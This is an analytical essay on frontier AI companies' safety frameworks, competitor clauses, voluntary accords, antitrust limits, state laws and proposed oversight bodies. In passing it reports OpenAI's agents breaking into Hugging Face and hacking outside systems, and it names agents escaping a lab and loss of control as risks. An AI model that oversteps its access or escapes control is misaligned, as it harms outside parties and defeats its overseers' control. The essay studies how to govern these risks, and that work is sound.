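Google DeepMind and Meta both updated their frameworks in April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind made at least one requirement stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, welcomes the framework's stronger protection of models against insiders and well-funded groups, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Protection against theft may be easier to keep under competition than a strict classifier, because it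 doesn't refuse customers' requests.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as significantly more rigorous than the original version. The framework covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Stricter safeguards at Google or Meta would make it harder for OpenAI to use its clause, which depends on a rival lacking comparable safeguards.

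xAI has advertised Grok as willing to answer what other models refuse, so it might seem the obvious rival for others to cite. But its weaker limits on sexual images would not activate OpenAI's clause. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to show that an xAI model had a dangerous ability in an area such as biology or hacking and lacked comparable safeguards there.

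### Does one company's caution still help?

The argument for a competitor clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can easily get the same help from a rival's model, but the company still blocks harmless users and loses customers. It may then make sense to relax the safeguard and put more effort into defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses.

This argument is strongest when the rival has no working safeguards, because an attacker would succeed with the rival's model anyway and a second model would add no risk. If both companies have flawed safeguards, a second release can nearly double the risk. For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each model's safeguards and the flaws are unrelated, the chance of success rises from 10% with one model on the market to 19% with two, because the attacker fails only if both models block the attempt (0.9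 × 0.9 = 0.81).

The argument also doesn't work for accidents. OpenAI's framework distinguishes malicious users from misaligned models, which cause harm on their own. One company's carelessness doesn't make another's models safer to run. If two companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model and causing serious damage, the chance that at least one does so is almost 2%. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies' control of their own agents did nothing to protect Hugging Face.

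OpenAI's clause could apply to safeguards against either misuse or accidents. Its condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should usually prevent OpenAI from weakening safeguards against accidents, provided that the company applies it strictly. A clearer rule would limit the clause to safeguards against misuse.

Companies also have to judge their rivals' safeguards from the outside. In protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far fewer requests about controlled pathogens and toxins than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, but it refused nearly all the openly harmful requests. Such tests also can't show whether Google monitors suspicious accounts. A competitor could still treat the results as proof that Google lacked comparable safeguards, and it would have a reason to do so if it wanted to loosen its own limits.

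OpenAI's advisory group relies on public evidence about rivals' safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

### How three companies could lower the standard

Suppose companies A, B and C each block 99% of dangerous requests in some area. Each has a clause like OpenAI's that lets it lower its safeguards if they remain stronger than a rival's. No company can see all of a rival's protections, so each underestimates its rivals' block rates by 4 percentage points. Each also considers its own change too small to matter and doesn't publish its real rate.

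Company A thinks B blocks only 95%, decides this isn't comparable to its own 99%, and lowers its rate to 96%. B then thinks A blocks 92% and lowers its rate to 93%. C thinks B blocks 89% and lowers its rate to 90%.

| | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Dangerous requests that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| A adjusts | 96% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| B adjusts | 96% | 93% | 99% | 4% |
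| C adjusts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 7% |

The average assumes that the companies receive equal numbers of dangerous requests. Each company believes it is still stricter than the rival it compared itself with, but each became the weakest of the three when it made its change. Together they let through seven times as many dangerous requests as before. The true increase could be larger, because determined attackers would look for the weakest model. If A adjusted again, it would think C blocked 86%, so A could lower its own rate to 87%.

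The decline could not have started if A had known that B blocked 99% of dangerous requests, because A would have had no reason to lower its own rate. Disclosure can also stop the decline after it starts. If A had published its real rate of 96%, B and C would have had to stay above that, perhaps at 97%. On average, about 3.3% of dangerous requests would then have got through instead of 7%.

OpenAI's requirement to share evidence is therefore an important part of its clause, although a company can't publish every detail without helping attackers. The clause would still let every company weaken its safeguards toward the level of a rival that really had become careless. Both companies mention the danger of a race to the bottom in their frameworks and present their conditions as a way to avoid one.

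Anthropic's third promise could have the opposite effect. If B found a way to block 99.5% at little extra cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match that rate. But if Anthropic underestimated B's safeguards, it might never realize they were better than its own.

### Changing the policy instead

A company can weaken its safeguards by rewriting its policy, without using a competitor clause. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies. In May of that year, Anthropic changed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees who could steal a model. Neither company gave a rival's weaker safeguards as its reason. Anthropic did cite competition when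 it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and that rewrite changed far more than a single use of OpenAI's clause would.

So the fact that neither company has announced using its clause is weak evidence that rivals have no influence on their safeguards. The history of changes to each framework is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish one, and Anthropic's board must approve every revision. Outsiders can therefore see what has changed, but they still have to judge whether the companies' stated reasons are the real ones.

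OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may limit how far the company can lower its safeguards. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. This commitment would still apply if OpenAI lowered safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, though the company has considerable room to decide what risk is acceptable.

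Companies can also be more careful than their policies require. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the best evidence so far that a leading company will hold back without a binding promise. The pause is a narrower step than halting development, which the old policy could have required. Anthropic can also end it at any time, including because a rival has caught up, unless one of the situations in its current policy applies.

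## Can common rules stop restrictions from being competed away?

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that industry leaders were coming to think a slowdown might be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

A common rule reduces the business a company loses by keeping a restriction. Suppose 80% of that lost business would go to other American developers and 20% to an open-weight model from abroad. If every American developer has to keep the same restriction, the company loses only the 20%. Companies could agree on such a rule, or a government could impose it.

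### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The White House (2023) announced in September that eight more had joined. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems but didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

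*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may protect their weights well without disclosing how. But rivals can't tell which ones do, and a promise they can't check gives them little reason to hold back.

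Companies did somewhat better with a promise that had a deadline and a visible result. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its first framework that month, 17 months after Anthropic's, so the deadline explains its timing better than Anthropic's example does.

The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document asks companies to have four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding."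 Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start."

A company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That penalty is real, but nobody can predict how large it would be. While the companies were promising to police themselves, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, internal controls are not enough, and the outside evaluators are the most valuable part of the accord.

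### What may competitors agree on?

The companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research and has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works, and thinks companies could go further by dealing with each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 by evaluating each other's models. They focused on models they had already released, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

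US antitrust law poses much less risk to joint testing than to a joint decision to withhold a product. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons, but judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

A federal statute on cooperative research guarantees this gentler treatment to qualifying joint projects, which can include experiments and exchanges of research results. It also limits damages, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). If a court found that an unlawful agreement had cost customers $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million under the statute instead of the usual $300 million.

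The statute excludes agreements that restrict output, and a coordinated pause is easy to describe as one. In such a pause, a lab that discovered a dangerous ability would notify its competitors, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had adequate safeguards. Felstead thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could see it as a classic restraint of trade. Four AI companies already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A company that pauses on its own avoids this problem because it has made no agreement.

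A promise by every company to block the same questions about biological weapons would fall between joint testing and a pause. It would resemble a safety standard, but it would also withhold something that some legitimate customers would pay for. The companies can't be sure how a court would treat it, and they have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests writing new guidelines. He would also have Congress permit limits on output that address a specific danger, if they are temporary and open to review.

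Some politicians want the companies to go ahead anyway. In September 2026, five sponsors of state AI laws called on all frontier labs to negotiate a framework for pacing development, with outsiders verifying that everyone follows it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they write that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But their statement can't protect companies from federal antitrust law. A federal law requiring the same pause would remove most of the difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

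### What do the state laws require?

The five legislators sponsored the laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

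New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

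These duties apply to all large developers, so none gains an advantage by skipping an incident report or an audit. But a duty to publish a framework doesn't determine how strict the framework must be. One company could require a classifier that blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests while another requires one that blocks only 90%, and both could comply. California also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law can therefore make a company explain a change like Anthropic's in February, but it doesn't forbid the change.

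In the simple race model, these laws penalize a company for breaking its own rules but not for writing weaker ones. They are still useful, because a company can't secretly abandon its framework without breaking the law, and its rivals are less likely to underestimate everyone else's safeguards and loosen their own in response. The fines are too small to do much by themselves, since $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Audits may matter more because they can reveal that a company isn't following its framework, but a company with a lenient framework can still pass an honest audit.

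The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting a common standard. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious problems. Felstead sees this as a way to improve safety practices across the industry.

### A standards body for frontier models

The main proposals of 2026 would go beyond publication. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private watchdog that Wall Street funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

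The body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). This could help with the antitrust problem, but probably only if Congress gave the body clear authority. Without it, a court might see a slowdown arranged by an industry-funded body as an agreement among its members.

Hassabis's comparison with FINRA also shows the weakness of starting with voluntary tests. American brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they can't avoid its rules by staying out. An AI company could skip a voluntary test to release a model sooner, and the companies most willing to skip it are the ones that most need testing. Amodei instead wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens, as the Federal Aviation Administration can block unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)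 presents this as the main difference between the two plans.

Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that administration officials were considering a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission similar to the one Hassabis proposed. But the accord in September relied on self-policing. When the White House presented it, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

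### The employees' letter

In their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees ask only for the tools to slow AI development later, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing. A July 28 copy of the list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz gives 1,224, and Willison found 1,324 by August 2. Support extended well beyond Anthropic. The July 28 copy lists 330 signers from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, alongside 533 from Anthropic, who made up nearly half the total. Amodei and Meta AI's chief scientist also signed.

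The request for tools addresses an obstacle to slowing down, since a company has little reason to do so if a rival could promise the same and secretly continue. But the letter doesn't say what the tools should be or when anyone should use them.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, and limits on the pace of AI development. The law would also set a "speed limit" on using new models to build better ones.

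Under this speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next. In his newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. It has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The difference between 14 days and 90 fits the idea that companies can afford more caution together than alone. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build each model and can't start until the waiting period for the previous one is over:

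| Wait | Days per model | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 | 2.7 |
| 90 days | 210 | 1.7 |

A lab that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't wait would fall more than one model behind in a year. If every lab waited, none would fall behind the others. The real delay would be smaller than this, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

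Outsiders would find it hard to enforce the wait from public information, since a company could use a new model in its research without announcing it. The evaluators are therefore important to the plan, because they would have access similar to an employee's and might notice if a company was breaking the rule. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

Congress may not pass anything like this. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The politics could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, though they may not support this plan.

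### Is similar vetting already a norm?

Even without a common rule, OpenAI and Anthropic both vet the users who get their most permissive hacking tools. Amodei believes companies can spread good practices by example. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei is praising his own strategy, and he doesn't identify a practice that spread this way.

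The shared danger is a simpler explanation for the similar vetting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both became much better at hacking within a few months, so each company had a reason to vet its users whatever the other did. Both also faced restrictions from the same government. Fortune (2026) reported that officials restricted GPT-5.6 because they found abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The June order can't explain all of the vetting, however, because OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for approved users in April.

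The explanations differ on when companies would stop vetting. If the companies are responding to officials, they may stop when the government loses interest. If they are responding to the danger, they should continue until they think it has passed. If vetting has become a norm, a company that dropped it would face criticism from its peers and perhaps lose staff, even if it had decided the danger was small. None of this has happened yet, so it is too early to call vetting a norm.

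Using evaluators inside companies is a somewhat better example of a practice spreading. Anthropic committed to it in September without waiting for others, and Amodei says the White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the practice spread through the accord, which the president asked the companies to sign, so they weren't purely copying a competitor.

### Would the rules mainly protect large companies?

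David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but doesn't want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic wants to slow a race it is winning.

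Whether the accusation is fair depends on the rule:

| Rule | Would it favor large closed developers? |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework and reporting incidents | Not much, if small companies are exempt |
| Annual audits or evaluators inside the company | Somewhat, because large companies can spread the cost over more sales |
| Testing before release | Only if the tests are slow and expensive, or the largest companies design them |
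| Monitoring users or withdrawing a model after release | Yes, because developers of open-weight models can't comply |
| Waiting before a new model helps build the next | Unclear: it slows the leader, but it also slows companies trying to catch up |
| Replacing state laws with a weaker federal law | Yes, because large developers would escape stricter duties |
| Restricting chip exports and distillation | Yes, it would favor American developers over Chinese ones |

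Audits are a heavier burden for smaller companies. If an audit costs $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but less than 0.01% from Anthropic, which brings in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Exempting smaller companies prevents the most extreme cases, but a company that has just crossed the threshold would still spend a far larger share of its revenue than Anthropic.

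Amodei and Hassabis reply that their rules would apply only to the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has also tried to limit its own influence over the process. Under the framework it published in June, according to The Decoder, evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. Congress could override state laws only with a federal system at least as strict. Anthropic would give companies 15 days to report serious security incidents, while New York allows 72 hours for critical safety incidents. To meet its own standard, Anthropic would have to shorten that deadline or show that its system was stricter overall.

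OpenAI's proposal is more open to the accusation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it explained how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than it described the tests, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress passed the override first, OpenAI would escape state rules before anyone had worked out the federal ones.

Sacks seems to object more to government control than to company influence. In July, he saw merit in Hassabis's industry-funded standards body and thought it better than direct federal regulation of frontier AI. In September, he praised the accord because companies were "accepting responsibility." An industry-funded body is at least as easy to capture as a federal agency, so his preference for one doesn't fit well with a general fear of capture.

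Anthropic can also point out that it accepted a waiting period and a training delay before any law required them. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected such rules to help Anthropic, but the shares had also fallen below their offering price the week before, so some of the rise could have been a recovery, and one morning of trading is too little evidence to tell.

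### What about open-weight models from abroad?

The hardest case for all these plans is a strong open-weight model from a company outside the rules, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why foreign companies would submit to an American standards body. The only incentive Hassabis offers them is that a model would have to pass the body's tests to be deployed in the United States.

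That incentive could work on a foreign company that wants American customers. It works less well on the developer of an open-weight model, because people can download the model even if the developer sells nothing in the country. The government could require American cloud companies to put classifiers on the copies they host. Many businesses would then get a restricted version, because running such a large model themselves is expensive. A well-funded attacker could still run a copy without the classifiers.

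Open-weight models also make a common rule more expensive for the companies that follow it. In the example at the start of this section, the company lost customers worth 2 to an open-weight model. If such models improve enough to attract customers worth 5, a rule that binds only American developers would cut the cost of the restriction by half instead of four-fifths.

A long waiting period could also reduce the American lead. If American developers made no progress for 90 days while foreign developers continued at full speed, the AI Security Institute's estimated gap of four to seven months in hacking ability would shrink to between one and four months, and a second wait could eliminate it. This calculation is pessimistic because American developers would not stop all work, and foreign developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from.

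Tighter controls on chips and distillation could preserve the lead that a slowdown would use up, which helps explain why Amodei wants them along with a slower pace. They would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, the conflict of interest that Stokel-Walker describes. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, opposes Amodei on this. Parekh calls China and open-source AI the "fault line" beneath the debate.

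An agreement with China could cover developers that American law can't reach. Amodei called for coordination on AI safety in his September plan, and he has welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But a hotline doesn't limit what anyone may build or release. An agreement that did would need a way to check on developers in both countries, which is the kind of tool the employees requested in their letter. It would also have to cover open-weight models before their release, because neither government could recall them afterwards.

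Until then, how much a common rule achieves depends on what it restricts. It can do little to keep an ability from attackers once an equally capable open-weight model offers it, but it can protect a restriction on a new ability during the months before open-weight models catch up. Rules that make companies control their own AI agents should remain useful for longer, because the release of Kimi K3 didn't reduce the danger from an agent that escapes from an American lab.
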